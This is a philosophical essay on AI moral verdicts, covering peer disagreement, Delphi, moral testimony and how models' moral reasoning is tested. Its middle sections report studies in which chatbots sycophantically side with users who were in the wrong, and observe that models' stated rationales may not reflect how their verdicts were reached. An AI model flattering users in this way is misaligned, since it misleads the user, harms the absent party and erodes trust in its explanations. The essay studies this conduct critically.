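In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. Two of them, who have been equally reliable in the past, get $43 and $45. Christensen thinks each should take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. This view is called conciliationism. Adam Elga defends a general version in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On his view, you should ask what chance you would have given yourself, before considering the question, of being the one who was right if the two of you disagreed. With a peer, that chance is one half.

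A common simplification is to average the two credences. If a builder has a credence of 0.8 that the dinner lie is wrong and a peer has 0.3, both should move to 0.55. A peer's objection can therefore leave a confident person nearly undecided, even if the peer gives no reasons.

Elga limits how far this applies to morality. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, such as what makes a life valuable. Each will think the other is wrong about most of these questions, and so has grounds for not regarding the other as a peer. People therefore don't have to give up all their controversial convictions, but they can also dismiss those who disagree with them most, which is worrying if they are the ones who are wrong.

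Thomas Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that people should believe what the evidence supports. If the builder assessed the case correctly and the peer didn't, averaging their answers gives good and bad reasoning equal weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly gives other people's opinions more weight but still counts the original evidence. Conciliationists can reply that the person who reasoned badly also feels sure they reasoned well, so the advice to follow the evidence is hard to apply when it is most needed.

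David Enoch's *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) objects to treating oneself as one measuring instrument among others. It argues that people have to judge from their own point of view. If an argument convinces you that a lie was wrong and someone else disagrees, their disagreement is some reason to trust them less on this question. Critics find this too convenient, because it lets you use the disputed belief as a reason to distrust the person who disputes it. Enoch still accepts that disagreement should often reduce confidence.

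Enoch says that a person is not a measuring instrument, but a verdict system is closer to one. It seems reasonable to treat Delphi's output as one reading among several and to compare its reliability with people's. But nobody can score reliability on moral questions, because there is no recorded outcome to check answers against. Kelly's approach is also difficult to apply, because Delphi gives no reasons to examine, and a chatbot's rationale may not be what produced its verdict. Builders can still make more modest checks, much like Rawls's, by finding out whether an objector knows the facts, has a stake in the answer and formed the view independently.

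### When numbers help

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when it is safe to trust a majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and 101 raters judge it independently. If each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of 101. If *p* is 60%, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If *p* is 40%, it is right about 2% of the time. Adding raters moves the results closer to 100% and 0%.

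Nobody can tell from the votes alone which case applies. If each rater in the 60 to 40 poll on the dinner lie independently has a 60% chance of being right, the split favours "the lie is wrong" over "the lie is not wrong" by (0.6 / 0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If each has a 40% chance, it favours the opposite conclusion by the same amount. Hardly anyone would be that sure of either answer from a 20-vote lead, which suggests that few people believe the theorem's assumptions hold for moral polls.

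Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time overall, but a shared prejudice affects a quarter of the questions. Each rater is right 15% of the time on those questions and 75% of the time on the rest. A majority of 101 raters will then be wrong on almost all of the affected questions and right on almost all of the others, so it will be right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. Adding more raters with the same prejudice would not improve this.

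If users share the raters' prejudice, their positive feedback seems to confirm the mistakes, and the few who object seem unreasonable. An objection from someone outside that shared background, such as an Indian user's complaint about Delphi's left-hand verdict, can be stronger evidence than hundreds of approvals because it does not come from the same source of error. Outsiders may have prejudices of their own, though, so their objection is a reason to reconsider the question, not a replacement answer.

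Builders can check a system's answers against fixed standards, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that don't depend on the current vote. But people had to choose those standards too, and the standards settle few everyday ethical questions.

### What an objection should change

Objections ask for different things, and a guest who replies to the verdict "wrong" could mean any of these:

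| The guest's reply | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "I really did have a fever" | The facts of this case, and so the verdict on it | The verdict on pretending to be ill |
| "I don't think it was wrong" | The record of people's opinions | The claim about what is wrong, unless the guest adds a reason |
| "My religion forbids every lie, so did I break its rule?" | The answer this user gets | The answers other users get |
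| "You excuse the same lie to an employer, so what is the difference?" | The general claim, for everyone, if there is no relevant difference | Nothing is exempt in advance |

A system usually cannot verify a correction of fact, but it can give a conditional answer, such as "If the guest had a fever, he did not lie about being ill." This avoids both accusing the guest of inventing an excuse and accepting a claim that may be false.

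Recording one more dissenting opinion changes a 60 to 40 split to 60 to 41. On the descriptive reading, the verdict reports what people think, so enough dissenting opinions should eventually reverse it. On the normative reading, they should reverse it only if they are evidence about whether the lie is wrong, which depends on who holds them and why.

Adapting to one user is harmless when it means using a blunter tone or applying a rule the user has named. It becomes a problem when the user's preference decides a question about somebody else. A guest, for example, can choose how strictly to follow a religion, but wanting to feel innocent doesn't settle what the guest owed a friend.

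Revising a moral claim takes the most work because it affects other cases. If the guest is right that the two lies are alike, the builders can consistently condemn both or excuse both, so they need another reason to choose. They should test the revised claim on related cases, such as pretending to be ill to skip a funeral, before applying it to everyone.

A thumbs-down button records all these replies the same way. If developers treat each click as a vote for a different verdict, a guest who only wanted to mention a fever may help train the system to answer that lying to friends is fine. Asking users what was wrong with the answer would prevent much of this confusion.

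### Siding with the person who asks

Someone who asks whether they behaved badly has a stake in the answer, and the person they may have wronged is not in the conversation. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots on 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them. In those cases, the chatbots said the poster was not in the wrong 42% of the time on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across chatbots. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The forum's answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

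*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 11 models. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

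The 51% doesn't by itself prove sycophancy. Every post in that set had a verdict against the poster, so any disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user, and a model that was lenient towards everybody would get a similar result. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) defines *moral sycophancy* as taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. A better test is therefore to describe the same conflict from both sides. If a model tells the guest that the lie was fine, and tells the friend, who writes separately, that the guest had no right to lie, it has contradicted itself. The test needs questions on which at most one side can be right. The guest may have been right to stay at home and the friend right to feel hurt, so a model could consistently tell each of them that they did nothing wrong.

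Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States to test how taking a user's side affects that user. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts that the forum had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

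| Experiment | Effect of siding on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral replies | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.03 | −0.49 |

One short conversation moved people's ratings of their own conduct by about a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither labelling the reply as coming from an AI nor giving it a warm tone made a significant difference to either rating. This suggests that builders can make a reply kind to an exhausted guest without making the guest feel innocent, as long as the verdict is honest.

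An important limit of the live experiment is that it had no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty, not from the first making them feel innocent. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case it was no loss that they became less willing to apologise. And the ratings measure intentions, which people don't always carry out. The first two experiments give better evidence of who was right, since the forum had blamed the poster in every story, but they are less realistic.

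In both of the preprint's experiments, participants rated replies that sided with them about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They also described the model that sided with them as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one, so people don't seem to recognise bias in their favour.

Preference training turns that liking into a higher score, whether the advice is better or just more flattering. *Social Sycophancy* reports that existing preference datasets already reward this behaviour. The friend, who might have made the opposite choice, doesn't get to compare the replies. Developers could reduce the problem by having people with no stake in the conflict compare them, or by asking users again a month later, when they know how things turned out with the friend.

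A model that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy but would also ignore good objections. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) therefore uses moral dilemmas without a known right answer to study what changes models' answers. The models moved toward views near their own but stopped doing so beyond a certain distance, which differed between models. They also weighed the same content differently depending on whom the prompt named as its source. The more capable models kept their answers when a majority disagreed but changed them when the group was unanimous.

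Yielding to a unanimous group would be reasonable if its members were independent and informed, since by Condorcet's reasoning their agreement would be strong evidence. In a chat, though, a user can easily make up a claim like "all ten of my friends say it was fine." Even if the friends are real, they have probably heard only the user's side of the story.

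## The reasons, facts and understanding that a verdict leaves out

Someone who types the birthday-dinner story into Delphi gets back a few words, such as "it's wrong". The reply doesn't explain what was wrong with the lie, which facts mattered or who thinks so. A chatbot usually adds reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict. How much these gaps matter depends on what the guest does with the answer. Delphi's critics feared from the start that people would take it as an instruction.

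### Prediction or instruction

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole project of computing moral judgements in the year Delphi appeared. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Delphi predicts what the people behind its training data would say about an act.
2. What those people would say does not settle whether the act is right.
3. Delphi's answers are worded as moral judgements, and a moral judgement tells people what they ought to do.
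4. So Delphi gives moral instruction that its method cannot justify.

Delphi's builders accept that it only predicts opinion. Even a perfect model of the Norm Bank would only reproduce the spread of answers from a poll of the same raters. Learning from an expert instead of a crowd doesn't remove this limit. *MedEthEx*, the Andersons' medical adviser, learned from an ethicist, and *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it only approximates what that particular ethicist would advise, while other ethicists might disagree with her.

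Talat and colleagues argue that opinion does not settle what is right, and give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on judgements from those places could easily learn it. They also call it a category error to average moral judgements as if they were guesses about an ox's weight. They don't need such a strong claim, because someone who thinks there are moral facts, as real as the ox's weight, can still accept that majorities have often been wrong about them.

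The dispute is about whether Delphi's answers are instructions. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive and "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better system should ever advise people.

The wording "it's wrong" weakens this reply because it names no population. Readers of a travel guide understand that "it's rude to point your feet at people" describes a local custom, because they know which country the book is about. Delphi's users have to supply that context themselves. The builders could have avoided most of the problem by having the program print "most of our raters would probably call this wrong".

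Better wording would not help where no person reads the answer. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's scores to choose between possible continuations of a story, and other researchers have used Delphi to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions. In these cases the predicted opinion determines what a program does, so it works as a standard whatever its makers call it. That may be reasonable, since avoiding acts that most people would condemn is a sensible default for a character in a game. But someone still has to argue for that default, because a prediction of people's opinions doesn't justify following them.

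Talat and colleagues also complain that Delphi mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Its answer to drinking soy milk when you are allergic to soy is "it's bad", although doing so is unwise rather than immoral. Jiang and colleagues later defended a broad approach, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This is a fair defence of including table manners, but an allergy is neither a moral matter nor a convention. A reader given only the verdict "bad" has to guess whether the act would wrong somebody, offend them or just make the reader ill.

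They also complained that computer scientists had done the work almost alone. This criticism applies less to the later versions of the study, in which Jiang and colleagues credit the philosopher Regina Rini with guiding the use of ethical theory.

### Who answers for the answer

If a friend tells the guest that the lie was wrong, the guest can ask why, argue back and blame the friend for bad advice. Talat and colleagues think that moral judgement depends on this kind of exchange. Societies gave up slavery partly because dissenters challenged what most people accepted. A system that averages existing opinions will reproduce the old view until enough raters have changed their minds.

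It is also unclear whom the guest should argue with about Delphi's verdict. The crowdworkers could defend their own judgements, but none of them judged this lie, and they don't control how the model combines their answers. Talat and colleagues note that the verdict is conveniently nobody's opinion.

The organisation running the system could take responsibility for its verdicts, as a manufacturer does for a faulty kettle. European data-protection law already lets people challenge some automated decisions that affect their rights. This would give the guest someone to blame for any harm, but not necessarily someone who can defend the verdict. A company could apologise, pay compensation and fix the software without anyone there having a view on whether the guest should have gone to dinner.

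Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to treat AI safety like seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics, and to leave moral decisions to humans. Jiang and colleagues doubt that regulation and human supervision can keep up with the speed and scale of AI systems. The seat-belt approach is also hard to apply to a general chatbot, because people already ask it moral questions and it has to respond somehow. It could set out the considerations and leave the verdict to the person asking, which would make the quality of those considerations more important.

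### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues tested whether people and models that reach the same verdict also give the same reasons. They chose 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and had three people judge each one. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of the cases, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (88.1%).

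When people or models judged an everyday act to be wrong, they also picked one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues compared these choices using *Jaccard overlap*, which divides the number of principles that both sides picked by the number that either side picked:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

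Suppose a person condemns the dinner lie for breaking a promise and being untruthful, and a model labels it wrong for being untruthful and disrespectful. They share one of the three principles mentioned, so the overlap is 0.33. The score ranges from 0 for no shared principles to 1 for identical choices.

The annotators also had to say why an excuse for not doing a duty was good or bad, and why someone's claim to deserve something was fair or unfair. They chose a single answer for these two questions, so the table gives the rate of agreement instead.

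| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles in cases about excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is good or bad about an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why a claim is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The difference between 0.420 and 0.350 is not large. People picked quite different principles, so most of the mismatch between people and models would also exist between two people. The last column also includes four smaller models with public parameters, which may lower its value. More strikingly, the frontier models came from three competing companies but gave more similar reasons than the annotators did. This fits the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found.

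People and models differed most clearly over excuses. In one case, a driver who is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether you owe the toll, but every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

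The toll-booth case is arguable, because the excuse does mention a theft. Some models gave the same classification to someone who wouldn't walk the dog because he had walked it the day before. That is harder to defend, because the excuse is poor but hardly a moral outrage.

The reason behind a verdict affects how the next case should be judged. If the dinner lie was wrong because it was untruthful, a blunt message saying "I can't be bothered to come" would have been better in that respect, but if the lie was wrong because it was disrespectful, the blunt message might be worse. A model could therefore agree with people about the lie but disagree about the message. Machidon and colleagues suggest that differences in reasons could have this effect, but they did not test whether these differences do. They also had only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, so other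 people's reasons might be closer to the models' or further from them.

### Whether the stated reasons did any work

Machidon and colleagues specify that they compared the reasons models *express*. A rationale is more text from the same program, and it may not describe how the program reached its verdict. If a model writes "wrong" and then explains itself, the written explanation cannot have influenced the verdict, although the same considerations may have affected both. Other influences never appear in a rationale. For example, Huang found that changing a verb can reverse a model's answer, and a paragraph about the importance of honesty would not reveal that.

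One way to test whether a stated reason affected a verdict is to remove it from the case. Suppose a chatbot's answer is that the lie was wrong because the friend had spent all day cooking. Someone could describe the same dinner in a new conversation, but change the cooking to ordering pizza. If the verdict and the model's confidence stay the same, the cooking probably made little difference. The test can mislead when a case contains two reasons that are each enough for the verdict, because removing one leaves the other in place.

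Researchers have hardly begun to do this for moral verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with some reference answer. In 33 papers the models also gave justifications, and 27 papers assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the models had actually based their verdicts on the justifications they gave.

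Snoswell and colleagues think this matters because a justification is useful to other people only if it shows how whoever gives it will treat similar cases. If the guest's friend says that lying is wrong because it damages trust, the guest can predict what the friend will think of other lies. But if a chatbot's rationale played no part in its verdict, the guest can't use that rationale to predict the chatbot's verdicts on similar cases.

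### Noticing what matters

Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their argument, a test that looks only at answers has a *facsimile problem*: a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Competence also involves handling many considerations at once, including some that are not moral and some that are morally irrelevant, according to the account of the same work in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). (If competence also requires concern for others and responsibility for one's acts, that overview adds, current language models don't have it.)

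Some newer tests, such as *MoReBench* (2025), try to assess the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can claim a model reasons morally without evaluating its written reasoning directly. But a model can select the wrong facts and still reason well about them.

Most tests don't check whether a model can pick out the morally relevant facts, because the test writers have already done it. A one-sentence case such as "I lied to my friend to get out of her birthday dinner" contains almost nothing else. A real guest's story might include the bus timetable, the new restaurant and a long complaint about work, and mention somewhere in the middle that the friend had recently been bereaved. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that made models extract the relevant details from unfiltered information.

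In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared performance on the two kinds of case. They gave six models 12 cases from published research. For each case, the models listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Lay people did the same. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model. Kilov, Snoswell and Lazar also worked on the survey, so this study doesn't independently confirm the survey's diagnosis.

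The second experiment used 12 new cases adapted from unpublished, naturalistic stories. The cases included irrelevant details and had no morally loaded language to signal what was important. The experiment also added answers by professional moral philosophers, and 586 new assessors made the comparisons.

Kilov and colleagues analysed the results with the Bradley–Terry model, so each model's score converts into a probability that an assessor would prefer its answer to a lay person's. For identifying the relevant features, the probabilities were:

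| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks, and each did better at one or more. On the new cases, three models did worse than lay people at spotting the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. None differed clearly from lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. The models' weakness was therefore deciding what to reason about, and a test made of tidy cases would not detect it.

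It is less certain that irrelevant details caused the drop, because the new cases differed from the old ones in several ways. For instance, the new cases lacked the loaded language, and the models may have seen the published cases during training. An experiment that used the same new stories and only added or removed irrelevant details would separate these explanations. The models are also old now, so the result is better evidence about how to test models than about what current ones can do.

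The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. This may be partly because Kilov and colleagues used each group's best answer to each case, choosing from about five lay answers but only three by philosophers. Choosing the best answers also gave both groups an advantage over the models, for which the researchers used the first answer.

The assessors may also have been unable to recognise better moral reasoning. On average, 73% of them agreed on which of two answers was better. If eight people chose by tossing coins, the larger side would still average about 64%. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was above chance, but it was weak enough that style could have swayed many of the assessors' choices.

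### Asking before judging

Sometimes the fact that matters is missing from the story. In the two versions of the dinner from earlier, 90% of raters condemn the lie if the friend has cooked for two, and 15% condemn it if thirty people are coming. Suppose 60% of the guests who ask about such a lie missed a small dinner and 40% missed a large party.

A system that can't find out which it was does best by always answering "wrong". Its verdict then matches that of a rater who knows the facts 60% of the time:

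0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60

If the system first asks how many people were coming, it can answer "wrong" for small dinners and "not wrong" for large parties. Now it matches the rater 88% of the time:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88

This gain came entirely from asking one question, not from any improvement in the system's moral judgement. A question is worth asking when a likely answer would change the verdict, so there would usually be no point in asking which day of the week the dinner was on.

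Only three of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models can tell when they need more information. The clearest example is ClarifyDelphi, a system by Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) that learns to ask clarifying questions about social and moral situations. Its training rewards questions whose possible answers would shift Delphi's verdict in different directions.

Standard tests discourage requests for more information. Machidon and colleagues told people and models to assume ordinary circumstances and not to add hypothetical facts. This makes the answers easier to compare, but a model would get no credit for noticing a gap in the story. Kilov and colleagues, by contrast, asked what further information would help. Four of the six models beat the lay answers on the published cases, and Gemini also had an advantage on the new ones. But a model that can list useful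 questions on request may still give an immediate verdict if it isn't prompted for them.

Asking questions also has drawbacks. Questions take up the guest's time and may require private details about the friend. They can also reveal which answer would earn a lenient verdict, and the friend isn't there to correct the guest's account. A system that keeps asking may never give a verdict. When the missing fact has only two or three likely values, it may be better to answer for each of them, so that the guest learns which fact makes the difference. The system could say, "If she had cooked just for you, I think it was wrong; if it was a big party, it hardly mattered."

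### Taking a verdict on trust

A guest who believes a correct verdict may still not understand why it is correct. Philosophers call believing something on another person's word relying on *testimony*. Nobody minds a guest relying on testimony for the time of the last bus, but a guest who believes that lying to a friend is wrong only because a website said so seems not to understand why it is wrong.

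Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone who takes a moral belief on another person's word lacks *moral understanding*. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. To understand *why* it is wrong, she would also need to be able to follow an explanation, put it in her own words, and judge similar cases in which the reasons differ slightly.

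Hills thinks understanding matters because people need it to justify themselves to others and to act well for the right reasons. She doesn't object to asking for advice, as long as people use it to help them think and don't simply adopt the conclusion. On this view, a bare "it's wrong" is about the least useful kind of moral help, because the guest would have to ask again about the next invitation.

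Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that people rely on others' moral judgement all the time and are often right to. Someone who is angry, tired or about to benefit from a decision may know that their own judgement is unreliable, and asking a clearer-headed friend is then a sign of good character. Sliwa thinks that when relying on testimony does look bad, something else explains it. For example, if a person needs to be told that cruelty is wrong, it is alarming that they didn't already know.

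David Enoch denies that people should treat themselves as one measuring instrument among others, but in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) he defends relying on better judges. He argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, deciding for yourself raises the risk that you will wrong somebody. It would be self-indulgent to make others bear that risk for the satisfaction of working out the answer alone. Enoch accepts that a person who defers may be missing something valuable, but thinks that avoiding a wrong can matter more.

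These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hills describes what a morally good person needs over a lifetime, while Enoch addresses what to do when a decision is due and a better judge is available. The guest could follow the friend's advice tonight and think about the reasons tomorrow. The positions do conflict if the guest always follows advice and never thinks about the reasons, which is easier when the adviser is a free program that answers in seconds.

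Enoch's argument also works only if the guest has reason to believe that the adviser is more reliable. People judge a friend's moral sense by how the friend treats others and whether the friend's advice has pointed out things they had missed. Delphi's brief answers offer little such evidence, and its accuracy score measures only how well it predicts raters. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that hopes for AI as a moral expert rest on two assumptions that still need examining: that moral expertise exists and that developers can build it into a machine. A tired guest might reasonably trust Delphi to report what most Americans would say, and that may be all the guest needs to guess how the friend will react.

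A chatbot that explains its verdicts does better by Hills's standard, and for that standard it matters less whether the explanation is the true cause of the verdict. A student can understand a theorem from a textbook proof even if the mathematician who discovered it reasoned differently. Likewise, if a chatbot points out that the friend can no longer take the guest's excuses at face value, the guest can judge whether that is right and apply the idea elsewhere. The true cause matters when the guest wants to trust the next verdict without checking the argument. A persuasive explanation of a mistaken verdict can also leave the guest feeling that they understand something that isn't true.

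### What people make of the advice

People who read moral advice from language models tend to like it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people on most qualities, including trustworthiness.

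In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with a more demanding standard, "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

As the title says, this is *perceived* expertise. Readers of a newspaper column are poorly placed to judge its author's ethics, and they could prefer a reply just because it is fluent, sympathetic and well organised. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that tried to control for style. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions which advice on 20 of the column's dilemmas was more useful. Matching the style removes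 one explanation for a preference, but the measure of quality is still the readers' opinion.

The raters in these studies were reading about somebody else's dilemma, so they had less reason to reward flattery than an ordinary user who has told a lie and wants to hear that it was fine.

*Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (Momen, De Visser and colleagues, 2023) let people question Delphi through either a humanlike robot or a web page and decide whether it was morally competent. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness, but they missed having justifications for the verdicts, and few intended to rely on such a system in future.

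They may have wanted the understanding that Hills describes, but they may also have wanted reasons only to check whether to trust the verdicts, or they may dislike the idea of taking moral advice from any machine. People's stated intentions are also a weak guide to what they do when they are exhausted and a friend is expecting them in an hour.

A developer could easily respond to this complaint by attaching a fluent paragraph of reasons to every verdict. If those reasons had nothing to do with how the system reached the verdict, they might still help a careful reader think. But they would also make other readers more willing to rely on the verdicts, which would be no more reliable.
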